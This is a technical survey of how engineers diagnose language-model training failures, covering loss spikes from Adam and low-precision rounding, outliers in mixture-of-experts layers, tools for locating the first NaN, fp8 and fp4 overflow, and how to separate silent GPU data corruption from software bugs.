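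Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, demonstrated this on the loss $\theta^2/2$, whose curvature is 1 everywhere. Gradient descent converges on it for any learning rate below 2. With Adam, the loss fell smoothly and then spiked, even at much lower learning rates. The spike always came when $\eta/\sqrt{v}$ reached about 38, which matches the theoretical limit. Adam's momentum, with its usual setting $\beta_1 = 0.9$, multiplies the stability limit of 2 by $(1+0.9)/(1-0.9) = 19$, raising it to 38.

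Once the weights become unstable, the gradients grow. This should raise $v$ and shrink the steps again, but $v$ responds slowly because it is a running average that gives each new squared gradient a weight of only $1-\beta_2$. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, a gradient has to be about 32 times as large as $\sqrt{v}$ to double $v$ in one step, compared with 4.6 times with $\beta_2 = 0.95$. In one of the team's examples, with $\beta_2 = 0.99$, the curvature crossed the threshold at step 782 and $v$ kept falling until step 845. With much shorter averages ($\beta_1 = 0.6$, $\beta_2 = 0.5$), the loss only oscillated.

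This also suggests why gradient clipping may not prevent a spike. Clipping limits the gradient's size, but the size of Adam's step depends on the gradient relative to $\sqrt{v}$. If $v$ has become tiny, a gradient well below the clipping threshold can still produce a large step.

To test the explanation on real networks, the team measured the curvature along the current gradient,

$$\lambda_{\text{grad}} = \frac{g^\top \hat{H} g}{\|g\|^2}$$

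where $\hat{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives after Adam's rescaling. For a model with 10 million parameters, this matrix would have $10^{14}$ entries. The team avoided storing it by using Hessian-vector products, which give the curvature in one chosen direction at a small multiple of the cost of a gradient.

A transformer of that size had seven spikes. Before each one, $v$ shrank in the embedding layer and parts of the attention layers by a factor of 0.999003 per step, almost exactly $\beta_2$, as happens when new gradients are too small to affect the average. The curvature along the gradient then rose above $2/\eta$ and stayed there, matching all seven spikes. To filter out noise, the team took the lowest of three consecutive curvature values, including the one from the following step. The match therefore supports the explanation, but engineers could not have used the measure as defined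 to get a warning in time.

The team then trained a 187-million-parameter language model on 100 billion tokens. It found the same pattern in the one spike it examined closely, and lowering $\beta_2$ made spikes rarer. This is good evidence that Adam's slow second moment causes spikes in small models, but whether it does so in large models is an open question. The K2 Team already used $\beta_2 = 0.95$, a value Bai and colleagues recommend, and still had hundreds of spikes. A direct test would need curvature estimates, which Bai and colleagues describe as demanding for models much larger than 200 million parameters. K2-Horizon's largest model is almost 2,000 times that size.

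The norm of $v$ in each layer would be much easier to get. It is one number per layer, and engineers can compute it afterwards because checkpoints include $v$. They would see the suspicious decay, but not whether the curvature had passed the threshold.

### Rounding in the output layer

The second explanation concerns slow failures from which training never recovers, which Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues call time-bomb spikes. In one comparison, two 404-million-parameter models had nearly identical loss curves for most of training, until the loss of the model with the higher learning rate began to climb and kept climbing.

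For each token, the gradients of the output layer sum to zero over the vocabulary, so plain gradient descent doesn't change the average logit. Adam causes the problem by dividing each gradient by a different $\sqrt{v}$, so the results no longer sum to zero. Suppose a common token has a gradient of 0.01 and a $\sqrt{v}$ of 0.1, while a rare one has a gradient of −0.01 and a $\sqrt{v}$ of 0.01. The rescaled values are 0.1 and −1, which don't cancel. Over many steps all the logits drift together, until bf16 can no longer represent the small differences between them.

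To measure the error in the bf16 logits, the team recomputed them in fp32 from the same hidden states (the values entering the output layer) and took the root-mean-square difference between the two versions. This error grew by orders of magnitude before each failure. The size of the logits was a less reliable warning sign because it also grew in fp32 runs that stayed stable.

The measurement needs full tensors but produces a single number. For a whole batch of K2-Horizon's largest model, the fp32 logits alone would take up about 34 terabytes, so an engineer would probably check a small sample of tokens.

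Several fixes work by keeping the logits small. The best known is z-loss, which adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda \log^2 Z, \qquad Z = \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Adding the same number to every logit adds that number to $\log Z$, so the penalty discourages this drift, which doesn't change the ordinary loss. With the usual $\lambda = 10^{-4}$, a $\log Z$ of 900 would add a penalty of 81, far more than the ordinary loss. Engineers can instead subtract the average output embedding (the layer's weights for one token, averaged over the vocabulary) from every output embedding after each step, or train the output layer with gradient descent and momentum instead of Adam.

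In tests on 28-million-parameter models, all three methods prevented the failure in all five repetitions and kept the rounding error small. But all three also stop the logits from growing, so these results alone don't show that rounding was to blame. The runs in which the team changed only the precision are stronger evidence.

Higher precision protects against the effects of large logits, but it does not stop logits from drifting and may let them grow even larger. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) reports an experiment on language models in which the average logit after 100,000 steps was 498 when the loss was calculated in 64-bit precision, compared with 183 in 32-bit. The paper suggests that uneven word frequencies drive the growth and that rounding partly holds it back. This fits with Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues' finding that logits also grow in fp32.

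### Attention scores and their gradients

In an attention layer, the model compares each token's query vector with the key vectors of that token and the earlier ones. A softmax turns the resulting scores, called attention logits, into weights that determine how much each of those tokens counts. Very large scores put nearly all the weight on a single token. Engineers usually attribute growth in these scores to the model or the optimizer.

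Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, found a training failure caused by the arithmetic. They trained a 450-million-parameter model with FlashAttention-3, a widely used GPU program for attention. Training looked healthy for 25 billion tokens before the gradient norm grew a thousandfold. The run never produced a NaN, but its final loss was 0.2 higher than that of a matching run with fp32 attention.

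The team first estimated the typical attention score in each layer from the average size of its queries and keys. The estimate was moderate in 22 of the 24 layers and huge in layers 5 and 11. The team then froze the model at 33.6 billion tokens and ran the same eight documents through it again, recomputing only the backward pass of those two layers in fp32. Every attention output and the loss stayed identical to the last bit, but the gradient norm fell by more than a factor of 100, so nearly all of the gradient had been numerical error.

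Part of the error came from a known rounding problem in the forward pass, and the rest from the backward pass. In exact arithmetic, the gradients of one query's attention scores sum to zero, so adding the same vector to every key doesn't change the query's gradient. FlashAttention-3 rounds these score gradients to bf16 before multiplying them by the keys, and the rounded values may no longer sum to zero.

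The paper illustrates this with four keys whose first coordinate is 65,536. The exact score gradients are $1+\eta$, $-1$, $-\eta$ and $0$, where here $\eta = 3/1024$. They sum to zero, so the first coordinate of the query's gradient should be zero as well. In bf16, however, $1+\eta$ rounds to 1, and the sum becomes $-\eta$. After multiplication by the keys and the attention scale of 1/8, the result is

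$$-\frac{3}{1024} \times 65{,}536 \times \frac{1}{8} = -24$$

The error grows as the keys get larger, and the wrong gradients in turn increase the attention scores. In the team's runs, typical scores in the affected layers reached 40,000 to 50,000 even with the forward pass fixed. With accurate gradients, the scores stayed under 10.

That repair stopped the gradient norm from exploding, and training remained stable to the end. But the median error in the query gradients of the affected layers was still 219% of their true size, which only a comparison with a more precise calculation revealed. A smooth loss curve is therefore poor evidence that the gradients are right. A correction that restores the zero sum reduced the median error to 0.34% and made each step 4.7% slower.

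The most direct warning sign would be the largest attention score in each layer, but it is hard to get because FlashAttention never writes the scores to the GPU's main memory. One sequence in one layer of K2-Horizon's largest model would produce about 3.2 billion scores. Engineers have to modify the GPU program or compute the scores a second time, according to *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites Kimi K2, a 2025 model whose developers limited attention scores with a method called MuonClip and reported training on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike.

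Huang and colleagues propose watching how the weights change. They subtract the weights of 500 steps earlier from the current ones and check how many independent directions the difference has. Random errors spread over many directions, while a systematic error keeps pushing the weights the same way. The stable rank of the difference measures this:

$$\frac{\|\Delta W\|_F^2}{\|\Delta W\|_2^2}$$

The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values (the strengths of the independent directions) divided by the square of the largest one. If the whole change lies in one direction, the stable rank is 1.

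The team tested this on an 8-billion-parameter model by cutting the precision of numbers that enter the attention's backward pass. In the most severe version, the stable rank of the weight changes had dropped to 51% of its normal value by step 15,000, while the stable rank of the weights themselves was still at 96%. Loss and gradient norm were both still falling at that point, and the loss did not start to rise until about step 19,000.

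A warning 4,000 steps ahead would be very useful, but the team had a healthy run to compare with. In a real run, engineers would have to judge what is normal from earlier steps or smaller models. The method needs complete weight matrices from two points in time but no activations, so engineers could also apply it to saved checkpoints.

### Outliers in the experts

In mixture-of-experts models, several teams traced spikes to abnormally large values inside the experts. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a model by the Russian company Yandex, describes a preliminary run in which the loss spiked while the outputs of the expert layers grew rapidly. Smaller models did not have the problem, but the team reproduced it in a model with fewer layers, the original width and the same number of active experts per token. This let the team test fixes with less compute.

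The team first suspected the router, but the instability remained after it tried a penalty on large router scores and a different method of balancing the experts. It then applied a z-loss to the outputs of the expert layers, which limited their growth and prevented the spike with no measurable loss of quality. The norm of each layer's output was enough to identify the problem, and the experiments with the shallower model narrowed down the cause.

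The teams disagree about the role of routing. *DeepSeek-V4* found that routing made outliers worse and that choosing experts with slightly older weights stabilized training. The fix made training about 20% slower while active, so the system turned it on only after a spike and later turned it off.

They also limited the values inside each expert. An expert in these models multiplies two intermediate results, so two large values produce a very large one. DeepSeek capped both at 10, which keeps each product at or below about 100, and saw no loss of performance. *InfiX-V1* added a cap of 16 partway through training, when spikes coincided with outliers in the last few layers. That cap is well above the 99th percentile of the values, so it affects only outliers. Yandex tried a similar cap and rejected it because benchmark scores fell. The gradient is zero beyond the cap, so the affected weights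 stop learning from those values.

Outliers can also grow with little effect on the loss. In the deeper layers of *Step 3.5 Flash*, the outputs of one or two experts per layer grew explosively while the others stayed normal, and the loss curve barely changed. The team found the problem by dividing each layer's largest expert output norm by the median. Limiting the experts' weights only delayed the growth, but capping their activations stopped it.

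In the opposite failure, some experts had almost stopped contributing, although the router was still sending them a normal share of tokens. This was also hard to see, because token counts per expert looked normal and the failure showed only in the experts' activation and weight norms.

Step 3.5 Flash also had sharp spikes after which the loss never recovered. They came from the arithmetic in its optimizer, Muon, which adjusts each update matrix through a short series of matrix multiplications. Resuming from a nearby checkpoint often avoided the spike, which suggested a numerical problem. In simulations, the calculation occasionally produced extreme values in bf16. The team switched this calculation to fp16, which is more precise, and the spikes did not return.

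### What each diagnosis had to measure

| Cause | Numbers that pointed to it | Evidence that confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| Adam's second moment decays | norm of $v$ in each layer | curvature along the gradient; runs with a lower $\beta_2$ |
| Rounding in the output layer | mean and norm of the logits | full logits recomputed in fp32; runs at three precisions |
| Rounding in attention gradients | average size of queries and keys in each layer | backward pass of two layers recomputed in fp32 on a frozen model |
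| Outliers in experts | output norm of each layer or expert | runs with caps or penalties |
| Rounding in Muon | loss, and its behavior after resuming | simulations; a run with fp16 for one calculation |
| Unusual data | loss and position in the data | reading the batch on the host |

Each internal quantity in the middle column is a single number per layer or per expert. Two of the confirmations required full tensors, but the accelerator could compare them itself and return one number. None of these diagnoses required an engineer to read raw activations or weights on the host during the run.

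However, this evidence comes from published successes. Teams seldom describe the statistics they checked that didn't help, or the tools they used to find the one that did.

A metric can also mislead if it measures the wrong thing. Some teams monitor the similarity between the router's weight vectors for different experts, assuming that similar vectors mean redundant experts. But adding the same vector to each one increases their similarity without changing any routing decision. Huang and colleagues compared finished models and found an average similarity of 0.00 in GPT-OSS-120B and about 0.5 in Qwen3.5-35B, though both routers spread their probability over the experts equally well, with an entropy of 94.4% of the maximum.

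## How do they find where the first NaN or infinity arose?

A NaN is easier to detect than a loss spike because nobody has to choose a threshold. Finding where it arose is harder than detecting it, because engineers usually see it first in the loss or the gradient norm, and both depend on almost everything the training step computes.

Huawei's *Overflow or NaN*, a troubleshooting guide for its Ascend AI accelerators, describes a model whose loss became NaN at step 1, the second step of the run. Hooks that printed the gradients showed a NaN at step 0, in the backward pass of a normalization layer. The loss at step 0 was a normal number because the program computes the loss before the backward pass. A check on the loss alone therefore catches such a NaN one step late, after the optimizer has written it into the weights.

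A single bad value is enough to ruin the whole model. Suppose one activation in layer 23 becomes NaN for one token. Attention mixes it into later tokens of the same sequence, even those that give the bad token an attention weight of zero, since 0 × NaN is NaN. The loss is an average over all tokens, so it becomes NaN too. In the backward pass, each parameter's gradient is a sum over the tokens that the parameter processed, so one NaN makes the whole sum NaN. Experts that received none of the bad tokens have finite gradients until clipping rescales all gradients using their shared norm, which is now NaN.

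After the update, every weight is NaN. AdamW's running averages stay NaN as well, because $0.9 \times \text{NaN} + 0.1\,g$ is NaN for any $g$, so restoring the weights alone would not repair the run.

### From overflow to NaN

Many NaNs start as an overflow. The largest fp16 number is 65,504, and anything from 65,520 upward rounds to infinity. Suppose an attention layer computes scores of 75,000, 10 and 5 for three tokens and stores them before the softmax:

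| | fp16 | bf16 |
|---|---|---|
| Stored scores | ∞, 10, 5 | 74,752, 10, 5 |
| After subtracting the largest | NaN, −∞, −∞ | 0, −74,752, −74,752 |
| Exponentials | NaN, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Divided by their sum | NaN, NaN, NaN | 1, 0, 0 |

Subtracting the largest score normally protects the softmax from overflow. Here it produces the NaN, because it computes infinity minus infinity.

bf16 has room for the large score and gives a valid result. But a score of 75,000 is still a sign of trouble, and in bf16 no NaN draws attention to it. Models trained in bf16 can also come to rely on its range. NaN losses are common when people later run such models in fp16, according to Hugging Face's *Debugging*, a guide from the company behind a popular library of models.

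Fp16 also rounds gradients below about 0.00000003 to zero, which is called underflow. Training programs therefore multiply the loss by a large factor before the backward pass and divide the gradients by it afterward. If the factor is too large, the gradients overflow. The standard response, as *LLM-PRISM* describes it, is to skip the update and halve the factor.

An occasional infinity is routine in fp16 training. But in a log that Hugging Face reproduces, the loss-scaling factor falls from 262,144 to 1 within 30 steps and the overflows continue. A factor of 1 leaves the loss unscaled, so scaling can't be causing the overflows, and the engineer has to look inside the model.

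### What fp8 and fp4 change

fp8 brings back the range problem that bf16 had mostly solved. The E4M3 version stops at 448 and has no infinity. Vasilev (2026), in *Golden Ruler*, found that the number 1,000 becomes 448 under the convention used for some chips, including AMD's, and NaN under the one used by JAX and TPUs. The specification allows both. The same overflow can therefore stop a run on one kind of accelerator and pass unnoticed on another.

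Training programs avoid most overflows by dividing each tensor, or each small block of it, by a scale factor before rounding to fp8. If a tensor's largest value is an outlier of 10,000, the factor has to be about 22, and every value smaller than about 0.02 rounds to zero. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that underflow can remove part of a gradient entirely, while clipping only shrinks an outlier.

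A common method, delayed scaling, sets the scaling factor from the largest values in recent steps, typically the last 16. This can fail after a restart because standard checkpoints don't include that history, according to *Rank-Aware Spectral Bounds on Attention Logits for Stable Low-Precision Training* (Emadi, 2026). Rolling back to rescue a run can therefore cause new overflows.

Emadi instead calculates a limit on the attention scores from the weights:

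$$|\text{score}| \le \frac{d}{\sqrt{d_h}}\;\sigma_{\max}(W_Q W_K^\top)$$

$W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that produce queries and keys, $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value of their product, $d$ is the width of the model and $d_h$ is the width of one attention head. The method needs no activations, and it prevented overflows where delayed scaling failed, in models of up to 70 billion parameters. But the limit is very cautious, and a conservative version left so much of fp8's range unused that the model's score on a knowledge test fell to 28.7%, compared with 32.6% for delayed scaling. A version calibrated on real data scored 32.7%.

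Low-precision failures don't always produce a NaN. *FP8-RL* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a 30-billion-parameter model with the 8-bit format E4M3 in both the forward and backward passes. Accuracy and response length dropped rapidly. Around the collapse, a measure of how often gradients in the expert layers exceeded the format's range rose from 26% to 41%. The paper recommends E5M2 for the backward pass because it has a wider range. The 4-bit format MXFP4 clips large values by design, so an overflow in it never produces a NaN or infinity.

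Engineers therefore need statistics on the rounding itself. NVIDIA's *Debug features* describes tools that log these statistics during training with Transformer Engine, NVIDIA's library for low-precision arithmetic. For fp8, the tools report the share of nonzero values that became zero (underflow), the range of the scale factors, and the mean squared rounding error. With delayed scaling, they also report the share of values clipped at the limit. For NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit format, they report only underflow and rounding error.

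NVIDIA's *Getting started* explains that the engineer chooses layers, tensors and steps in a configuration file, and Python code on the host collects the results after each step. The tools work only with PyTorch. NVIDIA says collecting fp8 and NVFP4 statistics has high overhead and recommends logging fp8 statistics only every few steps. The toolkit can also switch a single matrix multiplication back to high precision to test whether its rounding caused the problem.

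### Tools that run host code in every layer

Hugging Face's `DebugUnderflowOverflow` puts a forward hook on every module of a PyTorch model. Each hook records the smallest and largest absolute values of the module's inputs, weights and outputs. When an infinity or NaN appears, the tool prints the records of the last modules that ran, 21 of them in this example from mT5-small, a multilingual text model, in fp16:

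| Operation | Largest absolute output |
|---|---|
| Normalization | 4.65 |
| Two parallel matrix multiplications | 37 and 237 |
| First dropout (input: 8,760) | 9,740 |
| Third matrix multiplication | 62,700 |
| Second dropout | ∞ |

The model multiplies the outputs of the two parallel operations, and 37 × 237 is about 8,760. Dropout sets a random tenth of the values to zero and divides the rest by 0.9, so the second dropout would have turned 62,700 into about 69,700, which is above the fp16 limit. In the records, the values had already been growing for several operations, so dropout itself is not at fault. Hugging Face suggests running this part of the model in fp32. The next normalization layer would probably have turned the infinity into a NaN, so a tool that looked only for NaNs would have pointed to the wrong place.

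Collecting this detail slows training. *Model Instability Debugging*, from the computer vision company Lightly, measured a roughly threefold slowdown for a similar monitor, which also can't run with `torch.compile`. Forward hooks also miss NaNs that arise in the backward pass, but PyTorch's anomaly detection catches them. It checks the result of each backward operation, stops at the first NaN, and prints the line of the forward pass that the operation came from. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.autograd.anomaly_mode* warns that this slows the program and is only for debugging.

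Slowing the program can also hide the problem. In the Huawei Ascend case, the NaN disappeared when engineers added a tool that dumped tensors to disk, or when they made the host wait for each operation. An asynchronous mode, which writes the data only after the step, captured the NaN. The first 2,048 bytes of a gradient had changed between the operation that wrote it and the operation that read it, while the remaining 1,024 bytes were intact, which pointed to memory corruption. The software had let one operation reuse memory before another had finished with it.

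This diagnosis used raw values, unlike the loss-spike cases above. A NaN flag could have located the bad layer but would not have shown a contiguous block of overwritten memory. But the engineers had first reproduced the failure with fewer layers on 2 accelerators instead of 128, so they did not need raw values from the full-size run.

### Rerunning the failed step

JAX's `jax_debug_nans` setting lets the compiled program run normally, then checks its outputs for NaNs. If JAX finds one, it reruns the function one operation at a time, without compilation, and raises an error at the operation that produced the NaN. This rerun sends every intermediate result to the host, according to JAX's guide to its debugging flags. If one compiled function performs the whole training step, even the first check covers a lot of data, because the outputs include the new weights.

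If the NaN appears only in the compiled version, the rerun finds nothing, and JAX prints a warning and continues. *NaNs with torch.compile (inductor, mode="reduce-overhead"), OOM with backend="cudagraphs"* describes a failure of this kind, in which the model produced NaNs when compiled but not in eager mode. Infinities can also go undetected, because dividing a finite number by infinity gives zero, so an overflow in the middle of a function may leave its output finite. JAX has a separate setting for detecting infinities, but using it often requires turning compilation off altogether.

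An engineer can also save the failing batch and study it outside the live run. Lightly's `nancapture` copies every batch to the host, along with the state of the random number generator, and scans the gradients after each backward pass. If it finds a NaN or infinity, it saves the batch and the model state and stops the run before the optimizer updates the weights, so the last checkpoint stays usable. A later replay repeats the forward and backward passes and lists the parameters whose gradients are NaN. Training often takes two to three times as long with `nancapture` on.

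Megatron-LM can rerun the current step on the spot with the same data when the loss is NaN. It can't yet go back to earlier steps, so it will miss a cause that lies there, according to NVIDIA's *core.rerun_state_machine*. It would miss the cause of the Huawei NaN, for example. If a rerun gives a normal result, a faulty chip is one possible reason. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a team that tests the GPUs and the network first.

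### Flags computed on the accelerator

JAX's `checkify` adds a NaN check after each floating-point operation and returns the first error as an ordinary output of the program. JAX's *The checkify transformation* includes an example in which only the derivative fails:

```python
def f(x):
    return x / (1 + jnp.sqrt(x))

checked = checkify.checkify(jax.grad(f), errors=checkify.nan_checks)
err, _ = jax.jit(checked)(0.0)
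print(err.get())
# nan generated by primitive mul ...
```

The true slope of this function at 0 is 1, but the slope of the square root there is infinite, and the derivative code multiplies it by 0, which produces NaN. A wider number format would not help. The error message names the operation and the line of code, and the program stays compiled. But checking every operation adds a lot of work, and the host has to wait for the result to be able to stop the run. Chex, a JAX testing library, uses the same mechanism to check whole sets of arrays for non-finite values.

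Modular's *nan_check* describes a similar design in another compiler. The compiler inserts small programs that count NaNs and infinities on the GPU, and a separate host function raises the error.

AMD built its check into the library that performs matrix multiplications, so the training code doesn't need to change. After a multiplication, the GPU scans the result and sets a flag if it contains a NaN. Checking one multiplication in 1,000 adds 0.04% overhead, according to AMD's *Detecting NaN in hipBLASLt GEMM Output*. Engineers can then use the log to narrow the first bad multiplication to a range of 1,000 and, if the failure recurs at the same place, check each one in a second run. The scanner checks only matrix multiplications, so if a NaN arises in an attention program, the scanner reports it at a later multiplication. It supports fp8 but not fp4.

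The tools send very different amounts of data to the host:

| Tool | What it needs | What reaches the host |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's `DebugUnderflowOverflow` | host code in every module | two numbers per tensor |
| PyTorch's anomaly detection | host code at every backward operation | a yes or no per operation |
| NVIDIA's precision logs | host code around each layer and step | a few statistics per tensor, or whole tensors on request |
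| Lightly's `nancapture` | host code at every step, then a rerun | every batch, and the model state after a failure |
| JAX's `jax_debug_nans` | a rerun without compilation | all outputs, then every intermediate result |
| JAX's `checkify` | a flag in the graph | one error value |
| AMD's scanner | a flag on the GPU | the flag; the host also logs each multiplication's shape |

### One flag per layer

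For most searches, a much simpler flag narrows things down in a single step. The program checks whether each layer's output is finite and returns the answers with the loss:

```python
def loss_fn(params, batch):
    x = embed(params, batch)
    flags = []
    for layer in params["layers"]:
        x = apply_layer(layer, x)
        flags.append(jnp.isfinite(x).all())
    return loss(params, x, batch), jnp.stack(flags)
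```

If the model is sharded, `.all()` combines the answers from all accelerators. The program can compute the same flags for each layer's weights before the step and for its gradients afterward. In a model with 61 layers, numbered 0 to 60, an engineer would read them like this:

| Weights before the step | Layer outputs | Gradients | Where the first bad value arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| finite | finite up to layer 22, bad from 23 on | any | forward pass of layer 23 |
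| finite | finite | finite from layer 60 down to 18, bad from 17 down | backward pass of layer 17, or the gradient that layer 18 passed to it |
| bad in layer 9 | bad from layer 9 on | any | an earlier step |

These 183 flags fit into 23 bytes, so reading the tensors takes most of the time. If 4,096 accelerators share the K2 Team's batch, each holds about 101 megabytes of output per layer. At an assumed memory speed of 4 terabytes per second, checking all 61 outputs takes about 1.5 milliseconds.

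Returning each layer's largest absolute value instead of a flag takes four bytes per layer and also shows values approaching the limit, like the 62,700 in the mT5 example. The maximum is NaN or infinite if any element is, so it still shows which layers contain one.

If the program uses the flags to decide whether to skip an update, all accelerators must make the same decision. The Kempner Institute's *Debug training regressions* describes a health check that stops the run if, for example, one process has skipped a step because of a NaN and the others have not. Megatron-LM avoids such disagreements by combining the flags from all accelerators first, so a NaN on one makes them all skip the update.

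The flag identifies a layer but not the operation inside it. Flagging a dozen operations per layer in the forward pass would still produce only 732 bits per step, though each extra check could stop the compiler from fusing operations. Flags also can't show where a NaN or infinity arose inside a fused program such as FlashAttention, so the engineer has to use a modified version of that program or rerun the same batch with a slower one.

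## How do they tell a hardware fault from a fault in the code or the mathematics?

A flag can show that the first NaN arose in layer 23, but an overflow, a bug and a faulty chip can all set the same flag. Loss spikes are just as ambiguous. To test for a hardware fault, engineers repeat the calculation and check whether they get the same bits.

*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at ByteDance in which engineers started ten training runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. The loss spiked in runs 1 and 2, which made the problem look reproducible, like a bug or a bad batch. Runs 3 and 4 went normally. Runs 5, 6, 8 and 9 spiked, but at completely different steps. A bug in the code would normally fail at the same point each time, so the engineers suspected the hardware. They stopped the training, took the affected machines offline and confirmed that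 one GPU was defective.

Silent data corruption can also look like a crash in correct code. In another ByteDance case, a GPU made an error while recording which tokens go to which expert, and the program later crashed at a correct line of code with a message about mismatched array shapes. Hardware faults are rare, so engineers usually, and reasonably, suspect their software first, but according to Zheng and colleagues they often lose days or weeks that way.

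### How often chips compute wrong results

*LLM-PRISM* reports that Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to silent data corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3 405B on 16,000 GPUs, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two for Gemini. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) attributes 1.4% of Llama 3's unexpected GPU interruptions to silent data corruption. These figures are for models released in 2023 and 2024.

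*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent figures. It reports 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs during 35 million GPU-hours of monitored training jobs at ByteDance. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days on 10,000 GPUs.

Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure, such as a NaN loss. Meta's six incidents were all interruptions, so Llama 3 may well have had other faults that nobody noticed. ByteDance's count is also a minimum, because the system checked some operations only occasionally and others not at all. ByteDance's incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the period to five in the second, as the team removed faulty GPUs.

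Screening new chips can't catch every fault, because many develop with use. Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs. Tests before deployment caught a quarter of the faults, another quarter appeared within two months, and 40% appeared after about a year. The vendor's explanation is that heavy use slowly changes the electrical resistance of the circuits.

Many of these GPUs failed only on particular operations, number formats or input values. Some gave a wrong result every time the team replayed the workload, and others did so about once in 100 million replays. Temperatures, clock speeds and memory-error counts all looked normal. The error-correcting codes in GPU memory protect stored data but don't check whether a multiplication was right.

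### What wrong values do to training

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on real faults. The researchers obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud platform's tests and paired each with a healthy one. Both machines in a pair trained the same model on the same data, and the XLA compiler fixed the order of operations. All the healthy machines produced identical results, so any difference within a pair came from faulty hardware.

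The team measured the errors at three levels:

- **Within a layer.** After each attention or feed-forward block, the team replaced the faulty machine's output with the healthy one's, so that errors couldn't build up. Twelve of the 15 machines made errors in this test. On the worst machine, 2.9% of the values from the forward attention blocks were wrong. Errors often came in bursts.
- **Within a step.** Here the team corrected only the weights, after each optimizer step. The error in the gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's length.
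- **Over many steps.** Without any correction, the training loss stayed nearly identical to that of the healthy machines, but the weights drifted apart.

The weights drifted at similar rates on most machines, even though the machines' error rates differed enormously. The team concluded that a fault mainly pushes training onto a different path, and that the shape of the loss then determines how fast the two paths separate.

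The drift was often harmless. When the team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on faulty machines, the result usually scored about as well as a model fine-tuned on healthy ones. But on one question-answering task, the loss spiked on three machines. Two of the models recovered, but the third spiked near the end of training and scored 0%, compared with 91% on healthy hardware. A later study on real faulty hardware, *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, also found that the damage depends on how stable training is, and it reported NaNs in larger models.

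Real faults occur at unpredictable times and places, so other researchers inject artificial ones. Altenbernd and Wiesner flipped bits in the inputs of matrix-multiply instructions while training models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect on the loss. In bf16, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$, while flipping the highest fraction bit turns it into 0.75.

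Faults in the backward pass did far more damage than faults in the forward pass, because they go straight into the weight update. They sometimes raised the gradient norm from about 2 to as much as $10^{19}$. Gradient clipping limited most of these errors, but it fails if the norm overflows to infinity. The program then multiplies every gradient by $1.0/\infty = 0$, so the batch contributes nothing and the optimizer updates the weights using only its averages of earlier gradients.

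To catch harmful updates, the team tracked the root-mean-square size of the update in each group of weights, using the largest group value. If it jumped suddenly between steps, especially together with the gradient norm, the program recomputed the step. The team injected a fault about once every 100 steps and measured the loss on held-out text after 10,000 steps:

| | 60M | 350M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
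| No faults | 3.50 | 3.25 | 3.26 |
| Faults | 3.61 | 3.37 | 3.34 |
| Faults, with recomputation | 3.50 | 3.25 | 3.26 |

The detector added about 1% to the training time and needed only a few numbers per step. However, the faults were much more frequent than in real clusters, and the team switched the faults off during recomputation, when a real chip might make the same error again.

In *TrainSDC*'s experiments on two models with about 130 million parameters, the faults that caused visible loss spikes did less lasting harm than those that didn't. Researchers flipped bits in the output of one component at a time. Faults in the values or feed-forward layers caused large jumps in the loss that soon faded. Faults in the queries and keys hardly moved the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end. The softmax hides much of this error, but the model still attends to the wrong tokens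 and learns from them.

In the backward pass, the component mattered less than the size of the gradients. A gradient of $2^{-20}$ has the exponent code 01101011 in bf16. Flipping the fourth bit from the left, a 0, makes the gradient 65,536 times larger. If the program scales the loss by $2^{15}$, much as in fp16 training, the code becomes 01111010. Flipping the same bit, now a 1, makes the gradient 65,536 times smaller, which does little harm.

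The paper combines this scaling with computing the queries and keys a second time in every layer and checking four layers for abnormal changes in the size of the activations. The combination added 1.65% to the step time of a 1-billion-parameter model and 6.76% to that of a smaller one. With 100,000 corrupted values per fault, unprotected training diverged, while protected training ended within 0.001 of the normal loss.

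The researchers also tried Altenbernd and Wiesner's detector on the same faults. It prevented divergence but slowed training by 11% to 12%. When each fault corrupted only 10 values, the detector removed less than half of the resulting increase in the loss. Update size is therefore a useful warning sign, but it misses many small faults.

Both defenses assume that repeating a calculation on the same chip will give the correct result. That is often true even of a permanently damaged chip. All 18 of the ByteDance incidents came from GPUs with lasting defects, but none of those GPUs failed every time. One of them completed 49 of 50 identical small training runs correctly. Other defective chips fail on every attempt, and detecting those requires a second chip.

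### Recompute on the same chip, then on another

To test for a hardware fault, engineers restore the weights, optimizer state, data and random seeds from just before the suspicious step. They rerun the step on the same chip, then on a different one, and compare each result with the original bit for bit.

| Same chip again | Another chip | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| different result | matches the rerun | an intermittent hardware fault, or software whose result depends on timing |
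| same result | different result | a persistent fault in one of the two chips |
| same result | same result | the hardware computed this step correctly |

If two chips give different results, a third can show which one is wrong. If all the results match, engineers can check the code, the data or the optimization. But an earlier step may already have damaged the weights, in which case every healthy chip will reproduce the same bad result.

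Irreproducible results are the hardest to interpret. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a run on about a thousand GPUs in which the gradient norm triggered an alert after more than 3,000 steps. Experienced engineers spent five days rerunning the job with different settings without finding the cause. The cause was a race condition, a bug that makes the result depend on which of several parallel threads finishes first. It had corrupted a few rows of one GPU's gradients, and the loss at the next step differed from a correct run's by only 0.00001.

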